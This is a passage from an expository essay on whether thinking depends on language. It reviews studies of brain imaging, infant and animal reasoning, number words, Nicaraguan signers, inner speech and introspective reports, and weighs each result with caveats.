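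*Individual semantics in the human brain* (2017), a smaller study, compared individual listeners. Its 16 participants listened to an eight-minute story in a scanner and listed words for what had come to mind during each segment of a few seconds. Pairs of people with similar lists also had more similar activity in the middle part of both temporal lobes. So part of the variation in brain activity between these listeners reflected differences in what they thought of, which they could at least partly put into words.

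### Personal objects and personal finches

Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, noted that most imaging studies of how people see objects had looked for what brains have in common. They scanned people looking at pictures of objects and worked out which objects produced similar patterns of activity in each brain. They found that each person's set of similarities was unique and predicted how similar that person judged the objects to be.

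*Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* describes a more direct test of whether brain patterns reflect how an individual sees objects. It reports that patterns in two areas deep in the temporal lobe predicted a person's own judgements of how similar objects looked better than they predicted other people's, even for fine distinctions between objects of the same kind. This is better evidence of personal meaning than unexplained variation is, because scanner noise would not predict a person's judgements.

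Both studies used pictures, so they show that people see objects differently. They didn't test whether the same sentence produces different thoughts. The closest evidence for words is Marti and colleagues' survey of what people mean by words like "finch". Their estimates accounted for individuals answering inconsistently, much as Tuckute and colleagues accounted for noise. They estimated that the chance of two random people having the same concept was between 14% and 70%, depending on the animal, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

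Marti and colleagues also asked 1,000 people whether particular adjectives applied to the animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

Some of what people's concepts have in common comes from biology. *Mind Melds* gives the example of ultraviolet light, which no human can see, so nobody's concept of "blue" includes it. The paper also argues that learning verbal labels brings people's representations closer together. If so, shared words make people's internal states more alike, as well as hiding some of the differences between them.

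### The syrup on the pancake

A sentence can also leave out things that most people would think of anyway. To look for these, researchers use a language model's activations to represent a text's meaning numerically. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* shows that this can work well, since activations computed from the captions of photographs predicted activity in the higher visual areas of people looking at the photographs.

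Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning*, applied the idea to scans of five people who had read 627 sentences. They tested how well a model's activations for each sentence predicted the response in the language network. They then had another model write 70 paraphrases of each sentence, and used the average activations for the paraphrases instead. Predictions from five or fewer paraphrases were worse than those from the original sentence, but they improved with more paraphrases and were sometimes better than the original's.

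Next, Saha and colleagues used paraphrases that added details a reader might take for granted, such as maple syrup for "I had a pancake". Even a small number of these paraphrases predicted brain activity substantially better than the original sentence did. They conclude that the language network represents more than the text contains, and more than language models represent.

The benefit can't come only from averaging many paraphrases, since a few enriched ones were enough. But the five people had read the sentences in short passages, each about one topic, while the model received each sentence alone. Before reading a sentence about a pancake, for example, they might already have read about the breakfast. Some of the added details may therefore have given the model context that the people got from earlier sentences.

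Saha and colleagues also used scans of people who had read 1,000 separate six-word sentences. For these scans, the enriched paraphrases did no better than the original sentences. The researchers suggest that the model had little to add because the sentences were short and sometimes abstract. But these readers also had no earlier context to remember, so the result fits both explanations. An experiment with long, concrete sentences shown one at a time in random order would help decide between them.

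If Saha and colleagues are right, they have found evidence that readers' thoughts contain more than the sentence says, but little evidence that those thoughts differ between readers. They used the same added details for every reader, so the improvement must come from associations that readers tend to share. If a woman reads about a pancake and remembers her grandmother's kitchen, no general-purpose paraphrase would include that memory.

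Saha and colleagues had a program draw 100 images for each sentence and passed them to vision models, some of which had learned only from images. The models' average activations also predicted responses in the language network, sometimes better than some language models did. So at least part of what the network represents about a sentence seems not to depend on its exact wording.

### Captions from a silent viewer

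*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) generated sentences from brain activity. Horikawa scanned six people while they watched video clips, and trained a simple program to convert their brain activity into the activations that a language model computes for captions of those clips. For a new video, a second program started with a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly replaced or added words, keeping the versions whose activations best matched those decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result was usually a readable description.

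When Horikawa compared each description with the captions of 100 videos, it matched the right one about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. Shuffling the words made the matches worse, so the descriptions captured something about who was doing what, not just which things were present.

Horikawa then left the language network out of the analysis. Accuracy stayed at almost 50%, and the descriptions were still intelligible. With the language network alone, performance was much weaker. All six people were native Japanese speakers, and the descriptions were in English. These results fit the evidence from aphasia that people can understand events without the language network, and he hopes the method will one day help people with aphasia communicate.

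The method also worked when people recalled the videos from memory, though less well. For the best participants, the descriptions matched the right video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time, and leaving out the language network reduced this only slightly. Participants read a written description of each video before recalling it, and because the fMRI signal is slow, the recall scans may have included some activity from reading. Horikawa thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because he trained the program on activity from watching videos and it did worse on scans from the period when people were reading the prompts.

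Horikawa's results are good evidence that detailed, structured content exists outside the language network, but weaker evidence that this content goes beyond what a sentence can state, because his method turns it into sentences. He calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind. The language models may fill gaps with what usually happens, and he has not yet tested unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog.

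The captions used in training also limit what the descriptions can contain. Other people wrote them, 20 for each video, and Horikawa told the writers to describe what was visible, not how it made them feel. If one viewer found a clip of a dog charming and another found it frightening, both might get the same accurate sentence about a dog.

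## Infants, animals and the effects of learning a language

Adults with severe aphasia once had language, so infants and animals are a better test of whether reasoning can begin without it. If infants and animals can reason, some thinking comes before language, and Davidson's denial that animals think is probably wrong. Learning a language could still give people thoughts they would not otherwise have. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who lack words for something, such as exact numbers.

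### The missing doll

Infants can't report their thoughts, so researchers time how long infants look at things. They tend to look longer at events they did not expect. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage, raised a screen in front of it and then, in full view, put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer at one doll than at two.

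The infants could have noticed that one doll was gone by keeping track of each doll separately, without any idea of the number two. Even so, they had to keep in mind dolls that they could not see. With larger numbers, infants can only approximate. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke reported in 2000 that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

### Umbrella or doll

Infants also seem to reason by exclusion: it is either A or B, it isn't A, so it must be B. Logicians call this inference the disjunctive syllogism. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, tested it with short films. They showed them to infants of 12 and 19 months, ages at which children are only starting to talk. A typical film went like this:

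1. An umbrella and a doll with identical tops come on stage.
2. A screen hides both of them.
3. A cup scoops up one of them from behind the screen. Only the top shows, so the infant can't tell which one it is.
4. The screen goes down and reveals the umbrella. The cup must therefore contain the doll.
5. The umbrella leaves and the cup reveals its contents. Half the time it contains the doll, and half the time, impossibly, an umbrella.

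The 24 infants aged 19 months looked at the impossible umbrella for 10.5 seconds on average and at the doll for 7.7 seconds. The 24 infants aged 12 months averaged 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

To check whether the infants were just interested to see an umbrella twice in a row, the researchers made films in which the umbrella came out from behind the screen for a moment and then went back. The cup stayed closed. Then either the umbrella came out again, or the doll came out, which was impossible because the doll had to be in the cup. This time the impossible ending showed two different objects, and both age groups still looked longer at it.

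The infants' pupils and gaze also suggested that they were inferring which object was in the cup. In a third set of films, they saw which object went into the cup, so there was nothing to infer. When the umbrella appeared, their pupils widened more in the films that required an inference, and they shifted their gaze from the umbrella to the cup in 71% of trials, compared with 50% in the films that did not. Adults who watched similar films reacted similarly, but at a different speed. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* later found that infants could use such a conclusion to learn which object a person prefers.

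There are simpler explanations that don't involve the ideas of "or" and "not". An infant might guess that the umbrella is in the cup, see the umbrella somewhere else and switch to the doll. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues reply that this strategy still requires the infant to represent the alternatives, and that explaining the behavior as logical inference assumes less. But they accept that the infants may have relied on a sophisticated ability to track objects rather than on anything like a sentence in an inner code.

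### The cup that must have a sticker

Toddlers have more trouble when they must act on such an inference. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, hid a reward in one of two cups and showed 23-month-olds that one cup was empty. The children consistently went to the other cup, but a child who simply avoids empty cups would do the same. *A Continuity in Logical Development* makes a similar point about toddlers who hear that the ball is not in the bucket and look elsewhere.

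Mody and Carey therefore also used four cups, arranged in two pairs. The experimenter hides one sticker in each pair and then shows the child that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must have a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has a 50% chance of having one. A child who just avoids the empty cup will choose the cup that must have a sticker a third of the time. According to *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, children aged three to five passed this test and two-and-a-half-year-olds failed.

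When other researchers repeated the task with 100 children, even the two-and-a-half-year-olds did better than chance. But they also tried a version in which the experimenter openly took a sticker out of one cup. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so a child who habitually chooses the cup next to the emptied one gets it wrong. Only the five-year-olds beat chance on both versions. *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* reports better results from a game with gumball machines, in which 73 three-year-olds reliably chose the machine that was sure to produce the gumball they wanted.

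Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggested in 2020 that young children make a single guess and treat it as a fact. That would explain why infants succeed, since they only have to replace one guess with another. It would also explain why toddlers fail with four cups, since they have already guessed where the second pair's sticker is and see no reason to prefer the cup that certainly holds one. Kean and colleagues mention that the inference may instead require some competence in language, or that toddlers may lack the memory and self-control these games demand.

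Experiments with the word "or" suggest that children can make the inference before they understand the word. In *Logical thought and logical words* (2026), 24 three-year-olds did four practice trials of a wordless task much like the umbrella films and got 88% right. They then saw three objects, heard a sentence such as "The object is the car or the ball" and had to say which object was in the cup. They named one of the two objects mentioned 89% of the time. Another 24 children, who had practised a task that required no inference, did so 75% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 67% expected from guessing. Practising the inference without words had apparently helped the first group understand "or".

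### Apes and monkeys

In 2004 Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and let great apes see or hear evidence about the contents. Some apes chose the correct cup even when he shook only the empty one, so their only clue was its silence. An ape that had learned to avoid silent cups would also succeed.

In 2021, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues gave monkeys a version of the four-cup task and concluded that the monkeys could complete the whole syllogism. But monkeys, like children, could make the same choices simply by habitually picking the cup next to the empty one. To rule this out, researchers need a test like the version with the removed sticker.

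Apes also seem to plan. Nicholas Mulcahy and Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans kept a tool they would need later, in some cases overnight, and brought it back to get food. The apes may have valued the tool because it had gotten them food before, without imagining the next morning. It is hard to rule out every explanation of this kind, but none of them involves language. The studies therefore support the claim that some thinking does not use the format of a natural language, even if that thinking is simpler than the adult reasoning it resembles.

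### Three things words could do

Learning a word could extend thought by giving a person a new concept. A child who learns the word "cousin" may start to notice a relationship she had overlooked, and can go on noticing it without saying the word.

Words could also hold an intermediate result. Someone who adds 47 and 38 in his head may say "fifteen, carry one" to himself to keep his place, though writing it down would work just as well.

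Or words could be the medium of the thought, so that having the thought consists of putting words together. Someone who lost the words would then lose the thought too, no matter how good her memory was or how much paper she had.

Kean and colleagues accept that language can teach concepts and hold intermediate results, but deny that this makes language the medium of thought. They point out that people also learn many concepts by looking at things, and nobody concludes from this that people think with their visual system.

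### Numbers without number words

The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Number as a cognitive technology* by asking speakers to describe spools of thread. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone used *hói* for one. When they started with ten and took spools away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

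The researchers then set out some spools and asked 14 adults, nine of whom also did the last task, to put down the same number of balloons.

| What the experimenter did with the spools | Trials correct |
|---|---|
| Put them in an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Put them in a line of irregular groups | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Put them in a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
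| Put them in a line and then covered it | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped them one by one into a cup the participant couldn't see into | 12 of 36 (33%) |

In the three harder tasks, the errors grew with the number of spools. When the spools were covered, the answers typically varied by about 15% of the correct number, so someone who had seen ten would often be wrong by one or two. People make errors of this kind when they estimate a quantity instead of counting it.

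Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã understand that two sets can match exactly, but have no good way to remember an exact number. On this view, number words help people keep track of exact quantities across time and space, but do not create the concept of exact quantity. The first task is the weak point in this argument, because a person can put one balloon opposite each spool without thinking about how many there are.

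The first task has also produced conflicting results. Peter Gordon found in 2004 that the Pirahã made errors even on this task. Frank and colleagues suspect that the batteries he used rolled on an uneven surface. But when Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the task in 2012, participants again failed to match more than three objects consistently. Everett and Madora suggested that people in the village Frank's team visited had earlier learned some invented number words. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* also presents the studies as evidence that people need number language to recognise exact quantities above three.

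The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words only up to about five. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that they could approximately compare and add collections of dots far larger than they could name. But they failed at exact subtraction when the starting number was larger than four or five.

People who can count to different numbers provide a better comparison when they share a culture and language. Pitt (2022) and two colleagues tested the Tsimane', farmers and foragers in Bolivia, some of whom can count only to a number below 20. MIT's *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* reports that most of them could match numbers of objects accurately up to the highest number they could count to, and estimated beyond it. Schooling or familiarity with tests might explain why some people did better than others, but would not easily explain why each person's accuracy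 fell near the highest number they could count to. The link between counting and accuracy is clearer than its direction, because people with a better grasp of number might also learn to count further.

Brian Butterworth and colleagues, however, reported in 2008 that Aboriginal Australian children who spoke languages with very few number words did as well on number tasks as those who spoke English. Some children in the first group arranged counters in patterns to remember how many there were, so patterns can apparently partly replace number words. The children were also young and the numbers fairly small.

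Together, the studies are strong evidence that people use number words to hold exact quantities in memory. Pitt and colleagues' results suggest that learning to count may also teach people the larger exact numbers. The studies do not show that a person who knows those numbers must think about them in words.

### Signs for thinking and knowing

Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until a school for special education opened in Managua in 1977 and brought many of them together. The first pupils developed a simple sign language, and younger pupils who learned it from them made it richer. The older signers therefore had more experience of life but a simpler language than the younger ones, whereas experience and language usually grow together in childhood.

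In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested whether fewer than twenty adults and adolescents from the two groups understood that a person can have a false belief. The test used picture stories and very little language. In a story of this kind, a boy puts a toy away, someone moves it while he is out, and the participant chooses the picture that shows where he will look for it. The researchers also recorded how often the signers used signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, when they described short films.

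Most of the older signers failed the test, although they were adults with years of ordinary social experience, and they used few signs for mental states. When Pyers and Senghas returned about two years later, older signers had learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false belief had also improved.

This is good evidence that language can teach people about beliefs, but the sample was small, and nobody assigned the signers to learn new signs. Those who learned them probably also talked more with younger signers, and those conversations may have taught them how beliefs work, with or without particular signs. The results also seem to conflict with reports that infants understand false beliefs, but researchers, including Louisa Kulke and colleagues in 2018, have tried and failed to repeat several of those experiments.

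Rosemary Varley's patient with aphasia could still reason about other people's beliefs. If people thought about beliefs in signs or words, losing language should have taken that ability away. The signers' results therefore fit much better with the view that learning a language teaches people to think about beliefs than with the view that they think about beliefs in words.

### Friendly aliens and matching shelves

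Labels can also help people learn categories that they could learn without them. In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked adults to sort pictures of aliens into those they should approach and those they should avoid. After each choice, everyone found out whether they were right, and some also got a made-up name for that kind of alien. The names added no information, but the people who got them learned faster. Learning where each kind of alien lived did not have the same benefit.

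Names can also make sorting harder. Catherine Brojde and colleagues found in 2011 that labels slowed people down when they had to sort objects by texture or brightness. The researchers suggested that people have learned to expect names to go with shapes, so a name draws their attention to shape instead. If labels made all concepts clearer, they should have helped with texture too.

Relations between things are harder to notice than shapes, and words may be more helpful for noticing them. Jeffrey Loewenstein and Dedre Gentner (2005) showed preschool children two boxes with three matching places, on top, in the middle and underneath. They hid an object in one box, and the children had to find its counterpart in the same place in the other. Children who heard that the first object was "on", "in" or "under" the box did better than those who heard only that it was "right here", and still did better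 a few days later without hearing the words again.

In 2013 Gentner and colleagues gave a similar task to deaf children in Turkey who had not learned a sign language. The children's homemade gestures did not express these relations, and the children did worse than hearing children who had matched them on another non-verbal task. Both studies suggest that children learn from words which relation to look for. Holding a word briefly in memory does not easily explain the advantage that lasted for days, although the children could have remembered "under" and said it to themselves.

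### Blocking the inner voice

To test whether adults use words while they think, researchers can run a verbal interference experiment, in which people do a task while repeating words or syllables. If they need words for the task, they should do worse. Because doing any two things at once is hard, researchers also test people who do the same task with an equally difficult non-verbal side task, such as tapping a rhythm.

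Suppose people get 90% of a task right when they do it alone and 70% when they have to repeat words. If they also get 70% while tapping, they were probably just distracted. If they get 88% while tapping, the task may depend on words, or tapping may have been too easy. Kean and colleagues argue that few studies rule out such explanations. Their conditions for a convincing study are roughly these:

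1. The verbal and non-verbal side tasks are equally hard when people do each of them alone.
2. The verbal one harms the main task reliably more than the non-verbal one does.
3. The non-verbal one reliably harms some other task, which shows that it is demanding enough.
4. The verbal one occupies the language network. Repeating a syllable mainly occupies areas that control speech movements and process sounds, so it may leave words and grammar free.

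A well-known 1999 experiment shows why the conditions matter. Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, turned people around until they were disoriented and asked them to find it. People who had to repeat a recording as they heard it often went to the opposite corner, as if they had not noticed the coloured wall. People who had to clap a rhythm did much better. The researchers concluded that people need language to combine a colour with a direction, as in "left of the blue wall". But in 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that people could use the wall while repeating speech if they knew in advance what they would have to do. They also found that a spatial side task impaired people's searches at least as much as the verbal one, and that neither task impaired them in a larger room.

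Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies of this kind in 2023. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names, remind themselves what they are supposed to be doing, and keep track of mental arithmetic. Most of these benefits are aids to memory. They found less evidence that people need inner speech to combine different kinds of information, solve visually detailed puzzles or think about other people's beliefs. The method can't show whether people once needed words to learn a skill, and it is unclear what it blocks in people who report having no inner speech.

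Some of the best evidence comes from studies of exact number. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, gave Americans the same kinds of matching tasks that the Pirahã had done. When verbal interference kept the Americans from counting, they performed much like the Pirahã. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, adjusted the difficulty of the side tasks for each participant and found that only the verbal task had this effect, mostly while people were taking in the quantity. The Americans had known number words since childhood, but they had to estimate when they couldn't use them.

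For someone who counts spools, the word "seventeen" may be the only exact record of the quantity in her head, so it seems more like part of the thought than a summary of it. Users of the mental abacus offer a way to test whether exact calculation depends on words. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned to calculate by picturing an abacus and moving its beads in their minds. Verbal interference disrupted people who had not learned the method but had relatively little effect on practised users. Exact calculation with large numbers may well require a learned system of symbols, but imagined beads can serve that purpose instead of words.

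## Reports of thinking without words

Experiments that block inner speech reveal little about people who say they have none. Watumull answered that such people use words without noticing. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, of the University of Nevada, has instead spent decades asking people to describe their thinking while it is going on, and many of them report definite thoughts that came without words.

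### The moment before the beep

Hurlburt calls his method Descriptive Experience Sampling. A participant goes through an ordinary day with a beeper and an earphone. The beeper sounds at random, about six times a day, and she immediately writes down what she was experiencing in the last moment before the beep. Within 24 hours an interviewer goes over the notes with her. They repeat this on several more days.

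William James thought that people could hardly observe their own thoughts. He compared the attempt to turning up the gas quickly enough to see what the dark looks like. John Stuart Mill suggested that people study a thought by remembering it a moment later, and participants follow his advice when they write their notes. Because the beep is random, participants also can't choose moments that fit their theories about themselves.

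Much of the interviewing trains participants to observe their own experience. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) reconstructs a typical first interview. The participant first claims that she was "saying" something to herself. As the questions continue, she switches to "thinking", then to what she might have been thinking, and finally admits that she doesn't know. The interviewer leaves open whether she was using inner speech and tries to help her observe the next day's moments better. If she had only filled in a questionnaire, she would probably have reported inner speech.

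In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe a participant they call Abigail. When the beep sounded, she was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure the thought was about Julio and those two vehicles, but she found no words in it and "no image of Julio, or of his car, or of his truck".

Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, the experience of a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. The thought is already complete, unlike a hunch or a word on the tip of the tongue. It also tends to come all at once, whereas if Abigail had said the words to herself, she would have got to "Julio" before "truck".

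Another participant, Evelyn, was watching a commercial for an internet provider and wondering whether the provider was cheaper than a rival. During the interview she stated this thought at least four times, in slightly different words each time. By contrast, people who report inner speech usually soon become confident about the exact words. When the interviewer asked whether she had been thinking in words or pictures, Evelyn seemed rather helpless but kept saying that she was just thinking.

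### Thirty students

In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used the method with 30 students, who each described 10 moments. The table compares the results with those from *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019), in which 260 other students answered a questionnaire. They marked a point on a line from "never" to "always", or from "none" to "all", and the researchers converted each mark to a score out of 100.

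| Kind of experience | Share of sampled moments | Average questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | 26% | 68 |
| Inner seeing, or mental images | 34% | 66 |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 22% | 38 |
| Feelings | 26% | 74 |
| Sensory awareness, such as attending to a colour or an itch for its own sake | 22% | 62 |

The sampled shares add up to more than 100% because one moment can contain several kinds of experience.

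Students varied widely. One reported unsymbolized thinking in 80% of moments, and eight reported none. Some of this variation is chance, because each student was sampled at only ten moments. But if every student had unsymbolized thoughts 22% of the time, only two or three of the 30 would be likely to report none, and hardly ever would anyone reach 80%. The students therefore probably did differ in how often they had unsymbolized thoughts, or at least in how often they reported them.

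The questionnaire scores are much higher than the shares found by sampling. This comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, and someone who marks a point two thirds of the way to "always" may not mean two thirds of the time. But Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues compared the methods directly in three studies and found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as sampling did (*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, 2021).

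The questionnaire answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Half the questions asked what portion of the student's inner experience was of a given kind, and the average answers for the five kinds add up to about 280%. If these answers were accurate, the average moment would contain nearly three kinds of experience at once. That is possible, but it seems more likely that students were judging how familiar each kind felt.

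This doesn't prove that the beeper gives the right figures. Both methods rely on people's descriptions, and training could introduce errors of its own. A participant who learns that interviewers will ask for the exact words may stop reporting inner speech whenever she can't remember them.

*Pristine Inner Experience* (2018) describes a study in which 16 students read short stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway while the beeper sounded. The students heard an inner voice narrating the text in only about 3% of the sampled moments, although many writers assume that readers hear one. About a quarter of the moments included words of some kind, but often the reader was dwelling on one word from the story, commenting on it, or saying something unrelated. Mental images were frequent.

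Inner speech also takes different forms. Hurlburt and colleagues describe a woman who had just noticed a Thai restaurant and was saying "Thai food!" to herself, in her usual voice and with obvious enthusiasm. In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique discuss an example from Hurlburt and Heavey in which someone says inwardly that there is a very strong odour, but with a gap where the word "odour" should be. Some participants report the rhythm and tone of speech with no words. So the line between thinking in words and thinking without them may not be sharp.

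### Rhymes and word lists

If people differ in how much inner speech they have, this might affect what they can do. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested this in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, they recruited 47 with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores.

In one task, participants saw five words one after another and then typed them in order. The table shows the average number of words they put in the right place.

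| Words to remember | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, such as "plea" and "friend" | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar in spelling, such as "rough" and "cough" | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Similar in sound, such as "bought" and "wart" | 3.43 | 3.02 |

People with less inner speech remembered about 0.4 fewer words per list. They also had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictured objects, such as a bone and a cone, rhymed.

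Two other tasks showed no such difference. In one, participants alternated between adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next, sometimes with no reminder of which to do. In the other, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People tend to be slower at this when the silhouettes show two different animals of the same kind. Nedergaard and Lupyan had thought inner speech might matter for both tasks. They suggested, as quoted in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, that people with little inner speech often find other strategies, which would hide the differences.

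The study could also have missed smaller effects, since it had enough participants to detect only medium or large ones reliably. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and their findings from 93 people need to be replicated.

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for having no inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the groups performed differently on the tasks but denies that this shows anyone completely lacks inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan's cutoff supports this objection. They invited people who scored 3.5 or less on a five-point scale to join the low group, so it could include people slightly more inclined to agree than disagree with statements about talking to themselves.

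The word lists similarly suggest that the people who reported little inner speech were probably still using the sounds of words, whether or not they noticed. Both groups did worst with words that sound alike. Compared with unrelated words, the high group recalled 0.76 fewer words per list and the low group recalled 0.67 fewer. Someone who remembered only how the words looked or what they meant should not have confused "bought" with "wart".

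Hurlburt responded to both sides in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He argues that anendophasia is something people experience rather than a construct, which is psychologists' term for a trait, such as intelligence, that they infer from test results. If so, the evidence for it should come from careful descriptions of a person's experience. But even sampling can hardly prove that someone never has inner speech. A person who had inner speech in one moment out of twenty would still have about an 8% chance of reporting none in 50 sampled moments.

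### The shovel and the chicken shed

Everything so far depends on people describing their own minds, and psychologists have shown that people can be confidently wrong when they do this. Besides the study of the teacher with the accent, Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table and asked 52 passers-by which was best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

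In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, some of which were likely to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, some learned "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, which made them more likely to say "Tide". Across several such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Most students still remembered the pairs, but they usually gave another reason for their answer, such as that their mother used Tide.

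In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described an experiment with P.S., a patient whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. In such "split-brain" patients, an experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and, at the same time, a snowy scene to his right. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel.

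When they asked him why, his left hemisphere had to answer, because it controlled his speech. It had seen his left hand choose the shovel but had not seen the snow. P.S. explained without hesitation that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. He could have said he didn't know why he had picked it, but apparently his explanation seemed as good to him as a true one would have.

P.S. had an unusual brain, but ordinary people can do something similar. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. In three cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

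People noticed only about 13% of the switches when they happened, and no more than about 26% even counting everyone who later said they had suspected something. Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made, with about as much detail and confidence as when they explained a real one. Some praised the woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

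These experiments asked people why they did something, whereas Hurlburt asks what they were experiencing. A shopper who examined the stockings from left to right may have been right that the last pair felt softest and wrong only about why they chose it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to much better than they can report the causes of their behaviour. By that standard, Abigail's report about Julio's truck is the more reliable kind.

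The experiments show that a speaker's sincerity and confidence are poor evidence that her explanation is true. P.S. felt no difference between knowing and guessing. If people can't feel that difference when they explain their actions, they might also miss it when they report their thoughts.

### The box of cereal

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people who report unsymbolized thinking are unknowingly inferring their thoughts from their behavior and circumstances. One of Hurlburt's participants, Diane, was looking at a box of breakfast cereal in a supermarket when the beeper sounded. She reported wondering whether to buy it, and thinking that it was expensive and might go to waste because she seldom ate breakfast, all without words. Carruthers replied in 1996 that anyone who knew Diane's habits and saw her looking at the price would attribute just these thoughts to her. He thinks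 she quickly attributed them to herself in the same way, without realizing it.

He later developed this into a general theory, most fully in *The Opacity of Mind*, published in 2011. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a mental system for working out what others think, which uses what those others do and say.
2. They use the same system to find out what they themselves think.
3. The system receives only sensory kinds of information, such as sights, sounds and bodily feelings, together with mental images and inner speech.
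4. A judgement or a decision is none of these things.
5. Therefore, people learn about their own judgements and decisions by interpretation, which is usually too quick for them to notice.

On this theory, a person can be aware of inner speech itself but has to infer any thought that comes without words or images. Carruthers relies heavily on confabulation as evidence, because interpretation should go wrong when the clues are misleading. Chater goes further and doubts that there was a definite thought to interpret.

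People could also confabulate if they usually knew their thoughts directly and interpreted themselves only when, as with P.S., direct knowledge was impossible. Carruthers can answer that one method is simpler than two and that nobody can tell by introspection which one they are using. The experiments on confabulation don't show whether people have one method or two, since they were designed to make people go wrong.

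Hurlburt and Akhter point out, among other replies, that Carruthers's argument would also count against reports of inner speech and images, since people could be inferring those too. This reply answers a general distrust of introspection, but not Carruthers's later theory, which gives a reason for treating inner speech and images differently.

Hurlburt and Akhter also reply that people who invent an explanation would be expected to invent a plausible one. Many participants believe at first that thinking without words is impossible, and some are distressed to find themselves reporting it. If Diane had been guessing, she could have said that she was talking to herself or that she felt uneasy about the price. Hurlburt and Akhter add that beginners do guess, but usually guess that they were using inner speech.

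Participants' surprise is good evidence that they are not just repeating what they already believed. But the interview could still have led them to their answers. The interviewer asks whether the thought was in words or pictures. A participant who can find neither, but still knows roughly what was on her mind, can say little except that she was just thinking. She might say the same if there had been a few faint words she had already forgotten. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an interviewer could lead a participant towards reporting unsymbolized thinking, and that most of the studies come from Hurlburt and his colleagues. They call for studies by independent researchers.

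The content of some reports also makes pure guessing less likely. Dorothy, another participant, was dragging her feet down a hall and reported thinking that it sounded like an old lady. At the same moment, she reported, she was thinking that she should throw her dirty clothes on the pile. An observer might have guessed the first thought, but nobody watching her would have guessed the second. Carruthers could say that her interpreting system used memories or passing images that an observer would lack, but some trace of what she was actually thinking would still have had to reach that system.

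According to Hurlburt and Akhter, Carruthers agrees that people often have thoughts without words or images, and denies only that those thoughts are conscious. If he is right, Diane may have weighed the price against the waste without using words, and then inferred that she had. Her case would still support the claim that some thinking does not take the form of a natural language.

### Dreams in black and white

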